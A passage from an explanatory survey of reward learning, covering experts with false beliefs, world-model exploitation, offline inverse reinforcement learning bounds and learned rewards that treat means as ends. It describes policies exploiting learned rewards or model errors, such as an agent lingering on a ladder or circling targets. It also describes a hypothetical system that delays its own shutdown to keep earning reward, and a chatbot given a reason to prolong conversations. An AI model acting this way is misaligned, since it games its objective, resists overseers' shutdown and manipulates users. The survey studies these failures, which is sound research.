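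They tried both versions on 12 kinds of simulated expert in randomly generated 14-by-14 grids, with 8,000 demonstrated policies for each. Some experts had wrong forecasts. An "overconfident" expert thought her moves were more likely to succeed than they were, and an "underconfident" one thought they were less likely to. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that a perfect planner earned when it planned with the inferred reward.

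| Simulated expert | Network assumes optimal expert | Network assumes Boltzmann-rational expert | Learns from known rewards | Learns from near-optimal start | Exact planner, assumes optimal expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Overconfident, with random errors | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 98.9 |
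| Underconfident, with random errors | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| Average of all 12 experts | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning how the expert plans worked better than assuming it. But when the researchers removed the near-optimal start, the average fell from 86.4 per cent to 2.6 per cent, so the learner needed an assumption of this kind in practice too.

Shah and colleagues were nevertheless disappointed, because when the expert was optimal, an exact planner earned 98 per cent of the maximum and the learned planners earned less than 90. They concluded that using an approximate network lost more than learning biases gained. This is true for experts who make no random errors, but the exact planner did so badly with some of the other experts that its average was well below those of the learned planners.

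The grids also understate how harmful false beliefs can be. An overconfident expert takes risky routes but still usually heads for the best square, and a learner that identifies this square has nearly everything it needs. The driver's false belief, however, determines which road she chooses, which in effect changes her destination.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the planner. They train a network to predict the reward directly from a person's behaviour, using many tasks for which the correct reward is known. For all 12 experts in Shah and colleagues' benchmark, this method came close to the maximum and matched or beat the version that learned from known rewards. The loss that had discouraged Shah and colleagues therefore came from the planning network, not from learning biases from data.

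The method also works when the behaviour isn't an attempt at the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm only reached towards where it should have put an object, without picking the object up. The learner inferred the task well enough to train a policy that covered 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for a policy trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods made no progress.

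This took a lot of data, 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. In a related test where the demonstrations circled the wrong spot, the learner scored 78 per cent with that much data, but only 2 per cent with 80 tasks and 100 states each. When the labelled states didn't cover everything a policy might do, the inferred reward sometimes had loopholes that the policy exploited.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the learner's policy becomes the best possible given what the behaviour reveals. The proof requires a sufficiently flexible network, training that finds the best fit, labelled states from everywhere in the environment, and new people whose behaviour and rewards follow the same distribution as in the training data.

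The best policy for a group can still be wrong for many people in it. Suppose half of the training drivers who take the long road fear jams on the bridge, and half like the road enough to offset 28 minutes, while the bridge actually takes 24 minutes on average. The learner will predict the average liking, 14 minutes, and send everyone by the long road. Compared with the bridge, this leaves those who like the road better off by the equivalent of 17 minutes and the others worse off by 11. It is the best single choice for the group, but the drivers who fear jams are no better off than before. If all the training drivers feared jams, the learner would infer that a new driver who likes the road has no liking for it.

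Researchers also need a source for the known rewards, which in these experiments was a simulator. With people, a researcher can set a task, as in Lunar Lander, and assume that the participants want to complete it. That is reasonable for a short game, but it is still a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Tasks with known rewards are much harder to find for the things people care about most.

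### Experts who are still learning

These methods assume that the expert's beliefs stay the same while the learner watches, but people often learn as they go. Suppose the driver starts out as sure of her forecast as if she had seen four jams in five crossings. After five clear crossings in a row, she would put the chance of a jam at 4 in 10 and expect the bridge to take 36 minutes, so she would take the long road on only 52 per cent of mornings. A driver who knew the traffic and liked the long road would still take it on 85 per cent. The drop helps the learner tell a wrong forecast from a liking for the long road, which it couldn't do from a fixed habit.

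*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) found the same effect in simulations. In its simplest example, one button usually gives an apple and another usually gives a banana. If each button instead gives either fruit half the time, someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so her choices don't show which fruit she likes. Someone who is still learning the odds is more likely to press a button again if it has just given her the fruit she likes, which reveals her taste.

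On a five-by-five grid with 25 possible rewards, the expert who was still learning revealed more about her reward than the one with a fixed policy if both made many random errors, and less if both made few. But the learner has to know that the expert is still learning. It initially gave the true reward a probability of 4 per cent, and when it wrongly assumed a fixed policy, 181 demonstrations barely raised this. Getting the details of the expert's learning slightly wrong did much less harm. In one case, the learner still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent over most of the range of settings tested.

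The same error would affect a learner that watched our driver while she was finding out about the traffic. If she took the long road on 55 per cent of mornings over the whole period, a learner that assumed her beliefs were fixed and correct would infer a liking for that road worth 13 minutes. Early demonstrations did the most damage in Giles and Chan's tests, which is a reason to let people practise before recording them.

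*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what a learner can infer from such experts. In one of its models, the expert has *no regret*, meaning her average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks towards zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is only one state, the learner can assume that her latest action is the best. Its total loss is then at most 1 more than the upper limit on hers. For example, if hers is at most $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ choices, the learner loses at most 101 over 10,000 choices, or about 0.01 per choice.

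As with an optimal expert, no algorithm can find out how much a mistaken expert values actions other than her favourite, so the inferred reward may be useless when her favourite is unavailable.

The second model assumes that the expert is Boltzmann-rational with a known $\beta$ and that her estimates of each action's value approach the truth. If a learner infers these values from how often she has taken each action so far, its average error shrinks towards zero, although the error can be large for actions she rarely takes. In tasks with several states, the learner recovers $Q$-values rather than rewards, so it still needs the dynamics to plan in a new environment.

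Both guarantees require the expert to eventually learn the truth. If the driver gives up on the bridge completely, her average loss never shrinks and her estimate never improves, so neither guarantee applies. A learner that assumes her latest choice is the best one will then keep her on the long road.

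## What if the learner predicts the future wrongly?

A learner can infer the wrong preferences if its own world model is wrong, even when the expert knows the truth about the traffic. Suppose a driver knows that the bridge jams on one morning in ten and cares only about time. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, she takes the bridge on 75 per cent of mornings. The learner believes the bridge jams on eight mornings in ten, so it predicts a 52-minute crossing. To explain why she usually chooses the bridge over a 35-minute road, it infers that she likes the bridge enough to offset 28 minutes of driving.

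As with the wrong map in Nottingham, the inferred reward compensates for the error until someone corrects the traffic data. After the correction, the bridge scores 28 − 24 = +4, so the learner will keep sending her over it even if a 15-minute tunnel opens.

A wrong world model can also do harm when the reward is right. Suppose the learner knows that she cares only about time, and it considers 20 back-street routes that she hardly ever takes. Each really takes 40 minutes, but the learner has little data on them, so its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the lowest of the 20 is about 21 minutes on average. About two times in three, the lowest estimate is below the bridge's 24 minutes, and the learner sends her on a 40-minute trip. This is *model exploitation*, in which a policy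 looks good in the world model because of the model's mistakes.

### Inferring a reward from recorded data

Both problems matter most when the learner can't try things out. In *offline* inverse reinforcement learning, it has only a fixed set of recordings, as it might in medicine or driving. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, first train a world model $\hat P$ on recorded transitions, which needn't come from the expert. They then look for the reward that makes the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible:

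$$\max_\theta \; L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ comes from the soft Bellman equations, with the learned model in place of the real dynamics and one extra term:

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + U(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_\theta(s')$$

The extra term $U$ is a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty about what action $a$ will do. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy inside the world model and adjusting the reward. As in maximum causal entropy, each adjustment compares the expert's recorded trajectories with the ones the learner predicts. But the expert's trajectories come from the real world and the learner's from $\hat P$, so the algorithm can only maximise an approximation $\hat L$ of the likelihood. Zeng and colleagues prove that

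$$|L(\theta) - \hat L(\theta)| \le \frac{\gamma C}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \text{expert}}\Big[\big\|P(\cdot \mid s,a) - \hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big\|_1\Big]$$

where $C$ is a constant. The average on the right covers only the states and actions that the expert visits, weighted by how often she visits them. The learner can therefore do without data on most of the world, provided that it has plenty on the places she goes. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 9 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99, so the same model error matters much more to an expert who looks further ahead.

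The bound gives little information about places she seldom visits. A learner that wants to improve on her habits, or to plan for a new destination, may have to go there. An error about such a place can also distort the inferred reward. If the world model wrongly predicts 21 minutes for a back street, the learner has to explain why she prefers a 24-minute bridge, and may conclude that she dislikes back streets. The bound doesn't rule this out, because $L$ and $\hat L$ both use the learner's model to predict her choices. Zeng and colleagues guarantee that, with enough data and a reward that is linear in known features, the learned reward predicts her actions almost as well as any available reward could. But as earlier sections showed, a wrong reward can predict behaviour perfectly.

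The penalty $U$ mainly helps with planning. Suppose the learner adds two minutes to a trip for every minute of standard deviation in its estimate. The best-looking back street then counts as 21 + 20 = 41 minutes, so the learner chooses the well-known bridge. But a back street that really takes 15 minutes would count as about 35, so the learner wouldn't find it. The penalty also affects the inferred reward, because the learner treats it as one of the expert's own motives. If she avoids a road because she dislikes it, and the model is also uncertain about that road, the learner may attribute her avoidance to the penalty and miss the dislike.

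Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, using three sets of recorded transitions for each. It scored highest in six of the nine cases. On the running robot HalfCheetah, it reached 63 per cent of the expert's score with recordings from a mediocre policy and 92 per cent when the recordings also covered expert behaviour, which fits the theory. On the one-legged Hopper, it reached 70 per cent with the mediocre recordings, compared with 80 per cent for behavioural cloning, which needs no world model.

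### How accurate does a world model have to be?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a disagreement about rankings. Keep the reward fixed, and let $J_P(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $P$. The real dynamics $P$ and the model $\hat P$ are *exploitable* if there are two policies with

$$J_P(\pi) > J_P(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\hat P}(\pi') > J_{\hat P}(\pi)$$

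so that choosing the better policy in the model means choosing the worse one in reality.

A model can be wrong without any such pair. If the driver has only the bridge and the long road, a model that predicts 30 minutes for the bridge still ranks every policy correctly. Such cases are rare when there are more choices. If she can also take the 50-minute ferry, and the model's only error is to predict 45 minutes for it, the model still puts the three routes in the right order. But it wrongly ranks tossing a coin between the bridge and the ferry above always taking the long road. The coin toss really averages 37 minutes, which is worse than the long road's 35, while the model predicts 34.5.

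The paper's main theorem covers any set of policies that leaves room to adjust every action probability slightly. Within such a set, a model is exploitable unless the policies have the same ranking in the model as in the real world, or are all equally good in at least one of the two. The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the policy's value in the model and lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change are an exploitable pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two values always rise and fall together, so the rankings are the same.

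The theorem still holds if we consider only near-optimal policies, but the disagreement may be trivial. In the ferry example, taking the bridge on 98 per cent of mornings and the long road on the rest averages 24.22 minutes. Taking the bridge on 99 per cent and the ferry on the rest averages 24.26, but the model predicts 24.21. The model therefore ranks the two policies in the wrong order, though they differ by only a few seconds. A learner that looks for the best policy overall will still choose the bridge.

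To exclude trivial cases, the paper counts a pair only if both differences exceed some tolerance $\varepsilon$. It then calculates how far ahead a learner can safely plan. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, for any state and action. No pair exceeds the tolerance as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

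The left side is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps that matter to the learner. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is 11 steps. Planning 100 steps ahead with the same tolerance requires a $\delta$ of about 0.0001, so the model must be nearly a hundred times as accurate to extend the horizon ninefold.

This is a worst-case limit, and many models will do better. But $\delta$ is the *largest* error anywhere, whereas Zeng and colleagues' bound uses the average error along the expert's path, so a world model can be accurate enough to predict the expert and still be unsafe for planning.

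### Repairing the model by asking what looks realistic

A penalty for uncertainty keeps the learner away from places where its model may be wrong. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) instead tries to correct the model in those places without collecting new recordings. It proposes showing people two imagined pieces of behaviour and asking which is more physically realistic.

They don't ask which predicted future is better. In one of their examples, one prediction shows a robot reaching its goal in a maze in three steps by passing through a wall, and another shows it going around the wall in seven. Someone judging realism will choose the second, but someone judging success may prefer the first, and a learner trained on that answer will value the model's mistake even more.

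The choice model is the Boltzmann rule again, but the score of a clip is now its log-probability under the world model:

$$\ell(h) = \sum_t \log \hat P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Escontrela and colleagues used the same kind of quantity to reward the policy, whereas here it is used to train the model. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to passing through a wall and 0.3 to stopping at it. The rule then predicts that a person will call stopping more realistic with probability 0.3/(0.6 + 0.3), or one in three. When people keep choosing stopping, training raises the probability that the model gives it.

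Each comparison provides little information. Starting with an untrained model, the method needed around a million comparisons to match a model trained on 1,000 observed transitions. RENEW therefore starts with a trained model and selects which comparisons the expert makes. It trains three copies of the model, gets comparisons mostly for states where the copies' predictions differ, retrains the copies on the answers and repeats. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this on mazes, using 1,600 comparisons. The table gives the percentage of moves whose outcome the model predicted correctly.

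| Maze | Before repair | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 comparisons from random questions made the model slightly worse, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third. But on MountainCar and Acrobot, two control tasks with continuous states, random questions did better than RENEW when the model had the most training steps. The researchers suggest that disagreement between copies of the model is a less reliable sign of error in these tasks.

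All the answers came from a program that knew the real next state, not from people, so the results don't show how well the method works with human judgement. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's errors and uncertainty but didn't test whether policies trained in the repaired model stopped exploiting it. A planner may need only one error to exploit the model, such as a predicted gap in a solid wall. In a maze of 100 squares with four moves each, an error rate of 2.8 per cent could leave about 11 wrong predictions.

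The method is meant to correct obvious errors, such as objects that pass through walls. People are much less reliable at judging how often a bridge jams. Suppose we ask the driver from the first example, who believes that it jams on four mornings in five, whether a jam or a clear crossing is more realistic. If she picks the jam 80 per cent of the time, training moves the model's probability of a jam to 0.8. The learner should use that number to infer her preferences, because it matches her belief, but should plan her trip with the true probability, so it would need two world models.

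### Judging futures before they happen

A learner can also use its world model to ask about preferences before it acts. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method called ReQueST that invents behaviour and asks a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. It looks for four kinds of trajectory:

- ones where several copies of the reward model disagree most
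- ones with the highest predicted reward, which may reveal that the learner overvalues something
- ones with the lowest predicted reward, which should include the dangerous states
- ones that differ most from anything the person has already labelled

The main benefit is fewer accidents. In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap during training, and learners that asked only about behaviour they had carried out never encountered the trap. When the agent later started near the trap, it entered it 75 per cent of the time. With ReQueST, the learner generated hypothetical examples of being in the trap, asked about them, and avoided the trap every time. The users in these tests were also simulated.

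Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested the same idea with people. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena, where they could eat apples or fall off the edge, and the researchers trained a world model on the recordings. Training the reward took only another 10 hours of human feedback on imagined clips. The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but fell off at least 900 times while learning. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, all of them contractors' mistakes while exploring.

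Inventing useful clips takes a lot of computing. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) let a person make the clips by driving a car inside the world model. In their racing game, ReQueST needed over three minutes to produce each clip, so getting its best-scoring reward model meant about four hours of waiting. Driving took five minutes and gave more varied clips.

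The person then compares pairs of clips and says whether safety was the reason for each choice. If one clip is safe and the other shows the car on the grass, the learner trains towards a probability of 1 for the safe clip. If both are safe, it trains towards only 0.75 for the preferred one, so safety has more influence on the reward. With reasons, 500 comparisons took 66 minutes instead of 62. The trained car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences without reasons, but it drove more cautiously and scored lower than the best of them.

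### When the imagined future could not happen

Questions about impossible futures can still be useful. ReQueST has a setting that controls how strongly it favours realistic trajectories. In the trap test, the learner succeeded only when this setting was off, because it had to generate a jump straight into a trap that no single step could reach. The label was still correct, since a trap is bad however one gets there. In a racing game, however, unrealistic images were hard to interpret, and the learner did best when the queries were limited to trajectories that were possible under its world model.

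However, people's answers about which future they prefer don't correct the world model. Suppose the learner shows the driver an imagined trip to work that takes 10 minutes by a back street, and she prefers it to a 20-minute bridge crossing. She would rather arrive sooner, so the learner infers an accurate reward from her answer, but it then sends her down the back street, which actually takes 40 minutes. More questions about which trip she prefers won't reveal the mistake, but asking whether the imagined trip is realistic might, and driving the street once would.

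A model that leaves out a bad outcome is more dangerous. If it has no data on ice, it will show a car taking a frozen bend safely, and the evaluator will approve. Rahtz and colleagues found that their agent stayed about as safe when they removed every recording of a fall, because people had labelled states near the edge as bad. They point out that some tasks have no such states before the failure. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until it lets go.

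Poor images can also spoil the feedback. In Rahtz and colleagues' world model, apples appeared and disappeared, and long sequences sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. The contractors found it hard to judge distances, and the predicted reward fluctuated as the apples came and went. Image generation has improved greatly since 2022, but sharper images would not correct a wrong prediction and would make the error harder to notice.

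A learner can still infer some preferences from a poor world model. When Kazantzidis and colleagues cut the recordings behind their world model from 600 drives to 25, the model could barely reproduce a turn, yet the car trained with safety reasons drove almost as well as before. With 10 drives, the car could hardly drive at all. Wrong answers about safety did more damage than wrong answers about style. The car still worked when the researchers corrupted 60 per cent of the comparisons between two safe clips, but it failed once more than about 15 per cent of the comparisons involving an unsafe clip were wrong. A world model that often made grass look like road could cause such errors about safety.

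Rahtz and colleagues had hoped to check that an agent was safe by running it in the world model first. But the world model didn't stay coherent for a whole episode or match the arena closely enough, so they chose their reward model's settings by testing agents in the arena itself. For a task where accidents matter, such testing would bring back the risk the method is meant to avoid. Even a much better world model can't fully replace testing in the real environment, because a policy that exploits the model's mistakes will also pass a safety check run inside the model.

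## What happens when a means is learned as an end?

A policy can exploit mistakes in the inferred reward as well as mistakes in the world model. The inferred reward can be wrong because people often choose things for what they will lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she enjoys them, her AI assistant should cook them more often, but if she only wants to be healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

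Suppose the taste of ice cream is worth 2 to Alice and the taste of vegetables −1, but she expects the vegetables to bring health benefits worth 5 later. The vegetables are worth 4 to her in total, so she usually picks them. An assistant that assumes she chooses by immediate reward infers that the taste of vegetables is worth 2 more to her than the taste of ice cream. When a shop starts selling ice cream as healthy as vegetables, that ice cream is worth 2 + 5 = 7 to Alice, but the assistant keeps serving her vegetables.

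A *terminal goal* is something a person wants for itself, while an *instrumental goal* is something she wants because it helps her reach another goal. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a chess player often prefers clips in which she captures the opponent's queen, but only because this tends to lead to a win. Her reward should depend only on winning, while the value of a position also depends on everything that makes a win more likely.

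### How comparisons turn value into reward

Suppose an evaluator judges clips by their bootstrapped return, which adds what she expects afterwards to the reward in the clip. She compares two single steps from the same state $s_0$, one leading to $s_1$ and the other to $s_1'$. Her scores are $r(s_0) + V(s_1)$ and $r(s_0) + V(s_1')$. The learner assumes that she only adds up the rewards of the states she sees, so it explains her choice with $\hat r(s_0) + \hat r(s_1)$ and $\hat r(s_0) + \hat r(s_1')$. The starting state cancels on both sides, and the learner can match her choices only if

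$$\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_1') = V(s_1) - V(s_1')$$

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward equals the evaluator's value function plus a constant if the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through a chain. The true reward then affects the learned reward only through its effect on value. The result holds for any value function the evaluator has in mind, so errors in her forecasts also become part of the learned reward. In a task that can end, the constant may give the learner a reason never to finish, as in the delivery game.

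Longer clips contain more of the true reward but still only one estimate of the future, so the learner ends up with some mixture of reward and value. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy define a learned reward $\hat r$ as *conflating* the two if

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

for some positive number $c$, some number $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and no greater than 1. Here $V_*(s)$ is how much more than the long-run average an optimal policy would earn from state $s$ onwards. The numbers $c$ and $k$ are there because rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change which policy has the highest average reward per step. The *degree of conflation* is $\beta$, which has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in the Boltzmann rule. A learned reward with a $\beta$ close to 0 is nearly the true reward, and one with a $\beta$ of 1 is pure value.

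### A fish on the line

Even slightly conflating means with ends can lead to the worst possible policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy show this with three abstract states, which we can picture as stages of fishing. At each step of waiting, a fish bites with probability $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Once one bites, the learner can land it or keep holding it, and either choice gives a reward of $-1$. Landing the fish then brings a reward of $M = 100$, and the learner goes back to waiting.

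| State | True reward | Value, compared with waiting | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish on the line | −1 | 97.1 | 5 |
| Fish landed | 100 | 99.0 | 100 |

Under the true reward, the best policy is to land every fish. Each round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Under the learned reward, landing every fish earns 105 per round, or about 1.03 per step, but holding one fish on the line forever earns 5 per step. A learner that maximises the learned reward will therefore never land a fish. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can earn.

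The learned reward is exactly right for two of the three states, and its degree of conflation is only about 0.06. With these numbers, any degree above about 0.02 is enough to make the learner keep the fish on the line. The threshold is roughly $\varepsilon + 1/M$, so the learner is more sensitive to conflation when the goal is more valuable and rarer. If landing a fish were worth 1,000 and a fish bit only once every thousand steps, a $\beta$ of just over 0.002 would be enough.

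This happens because value already includes future reward. A learner that sums value over 100 steps of holding a fish counts the same future catch 100 times. It can keep holding the fish indefinitely, but no policy can land a fish on more than about one step in 102.

The general theorem is that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the learner ends up with the worst policy if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. If the learner gets its reward entirely from single-step comparisons, so that $\beta$ is 1, this happens for almost any goal worth pursuing. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $M$ only has to exceed about 1.01.

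Two properties make an environment sensitive in this way:

- Some states have a high reward, but the learner can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the learner can visit them often.

Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on a five-by-five grid that lacks the first property, because the robot could stay at the goal. Even a learner that used value as reward would go to the goal and stay, since no other square has a higher value.

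Learning reward and value separately, as their method does, should reduce conflation. But the typical error of 0.1 that remained on that grid would be too large in the fishing example. With rewards again scaled from 0 to 1, even an error of 0.02 is too large there if it makes holding a fish look better than it is.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. In a common treatment, a patient practises resisting a compulsion, such as washing their hands, first for perhaps a minute and then for longer. A reward learned from experts' choices between transcripts would probably favour these short exercises, because they lead towards a cure. But the therapy and the reward both end once the patient is cured, so the AI therapist could earn more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. A responsible company would notice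 and correct this, but the AI therapist might then repeat a different intermediate step.

In another of their hypothetical cases, a person wants an AI system to shut down. She values steps towards shutdown, so a learned reward may favour them. The system could then earn more reward by staying on and repeating those steps than by shutting down. Here shutdown is the goal, whereas the more familiar worry is that a system will avoid shutdown because it needs to be running to achieve some other goal.

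### Stuck at the top of a ladder

The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy expect similar failures in more complex environments that have the two properties, but leave a general theorem to future work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They rely on examples for realistic environments, and the clearest come from video games.

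In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained policies on nine games using an expert's demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In one experiment, they took the reward model from their most successful run, stopped updating it and trained a new policy on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policy scored much worse than policies trained while the comparisons continued, and the reward predicted by the model rose as the game score collapsed.

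In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The trained policy climbed to the top rung and stayed there. This fits the two properties well, since the player can collect the key only once but can stand on the ladder indefinitely. In Private Eye, the policy moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, without jumping up to catch him. At other times it jumped but missed. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy consider this a separate problem, because the learned reward seems to have counted a near miss as a success.

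The ladder example is weaker evidence about people than it first appears. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) presents it as a result of people's comparisons and credits it to Christiano and colleagues' earlier study, but that study didn't include Montezuma's Revenge. In most of Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, a program that knew the game's score made the comparisons. A program probably also made them for the reward models that Ibarz and colleagues stopped updating, because the researchers chose each model from several runs and had only one suitable run with human answers.

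A program that compares the points scored in two clips doesn't anticipate anything. Ibarz and colleagues instead point to timing, because the learned rewards matched the true ones less well over short intervals than over long ones. The moment before a reward often appears in the same clip as the reward, so a model trained on whole clips can easily give some of the credit to the wrong moment. The learner may therefore treat a means as an end even if the evaluator doesn't.

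More direct evidence comes from their experiments with human contractors, who were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. In Pong and Breakout, where the player hits a ball with a paddle, the contractors still cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Dropping the ball therefore sometimes led to a higher learned reward, because an easy hit followed the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the policy became passive. Mistaken answers also contributed to the poor result.

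The contractors also preferred clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They may have hoped to encourage exploration, but their preference created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the policy repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation of the reward only when they stopped updating the reward model. If a policy starts to linger on a ladder while comparisons continue, an evaluator can mark those clips as bad. This works well when the evaluator is a program that counts points, but a person who judges by value may keep preferring a clip of the player on the top rung to one of the player wandering below. In the experiments with contractors, the reward pits appeared even though comparisons continued.

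### When rewarding progress helps

There is a good argument that treating means as ends should be fairly harmless, or even useful. If the learned reward is high in states that people consider promising, it should lead the learner to do a task much as a person would. Such a reward can also speed up learning. A learner rewarded only for a rare success may act almost at random for a long time before it succeeds, while rewards for progress let it start improving straight away. Some researchers use the same idea to explain why animals evolved a desire for food and play, which contribute to reproduction only indirectly.

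Christiano and colleagues suggested that human feedback can work better than the true reward for this reason, and Ibarz and colleagues found some support for it. In Beamrider, a shooting game, the contractors' answers led to better play than the program's answers did, probably because people rewarded progress. But this happened in only one of the nine games, and the contractors' answers worked clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

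Engineers who write rewards for progress by hand have had the same mixed results. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* cites a boat-racing game that rewarded players for hitting targets along the course. The trained boat circled, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist earned reward for getting closer to its destination and learned to circle it at varying distances. The cyclist must have gained more reward by approaching the destination than it lost by moving away.

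Potential-based shaping avoids such loops because it rewards changes in prospects, so a learner that leaves a promising state loses the reward it got for entering. If we use value as the potential in the fishing example, the learner gets 97.1 once, when the fish bites. While it holds the fish, the potential doesn't change, so it still loses 1 at each step. Under conflation, where value replaces the reward, the learner gets 97.1 at every step it holds the fish.

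### Advantage mistaken for reward

The learner makes a different error when evaluators judge how good a decision was instead of how good the resulting situation is. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that assumes people choose by partial return when they actually choose by regret. The learner then treats the advantage of each action as its reward.

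Learning a means as an end does no harm if the learner learns the advantages exactly. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and any other has a negative one, so the learner can do no better than take the best action every time, whatever discount factor it uses. In the fishing example, landing the fish has an advantage of 0 and holding it has −1.97, made up of a penalty of 1 for holding and the 0.97 per step that the learner could otherwise get.

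Using the exact advantage as a reward is the same as shaping the true reward with the optimal value as the potential. This makes the task very easy to learn, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward.

Problems arise when the learner has only estimates of the advantages. These may all be too high or too low by the same constant, an error that comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal. Suppose the delivery van pays a dollar for every move. If it drives round a block in four moves, it ends up where it started, and the exact advantages of those moves add up to −4. If every estimate is 1.5 too high, they add up to +2, and without discounting the van can collect unlimited reward by driving round the block forever. If every loop has a negative total instead, the learner will always end the task, even when it would do better to carry on.

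Knox and colleagues tested this on 90 small grids, using simulated evaluators who chose by regret. They compared two learners. One treated the estimated advantages as rewards and planned ahead. The other took the action with the highest estimate, so adding a constant to every estimate would not change its choices. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the total for the best loop correctly predicted which learner would do better, and in the other two both were close to optimal.

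Shifting the estimates so that the best action in every state scored exactly 0 would remove the difference completely. The researchers don't recommend this, because it could change the best policy if people choose by partial return. A safer remedy is to include clips that continue after the task ends, with zero reward for each extra step. On 30 random grids, a learner that treated the estimates as rewards performed poorly without these clips. Adding them significantly improved its performance at every amount of data except the smallest, 300 comparisons. The clips moved the best estimate in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.

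On 100 random grids, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm also learned faster from estimated advantages than from the true reward, and fastest from the exact advantages. Knox and colleagues conclude that mistaking advantage for reward is "not particularly harmful" if the training data deal with the problem of endings, and suggest that this may be why learners that assume partial return often work well. They still warn against relying on it because, even with the extra clips, the estimates often contain an arbitrary bias towards ending a task or prolonging it.

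They apply the same reasoning to chatbots such as the original ChatGPT. Its developers trained a reward model on people's comparisons of replies, then trained the chatbot to maximise the score of its next reply, ignoring the scores of later ones. This is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, because a reply can affect the rest of the conversation. If the scores are advantages, they already include that effect, so choosing the reply with the highest score is correct. Adding up the scores over a whole conversation would bring back the problem of loops, and a constant error in them could give the chatbot a reason to keep the user talking.

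## What if the evaluator's prediction depends on what the learner shows?

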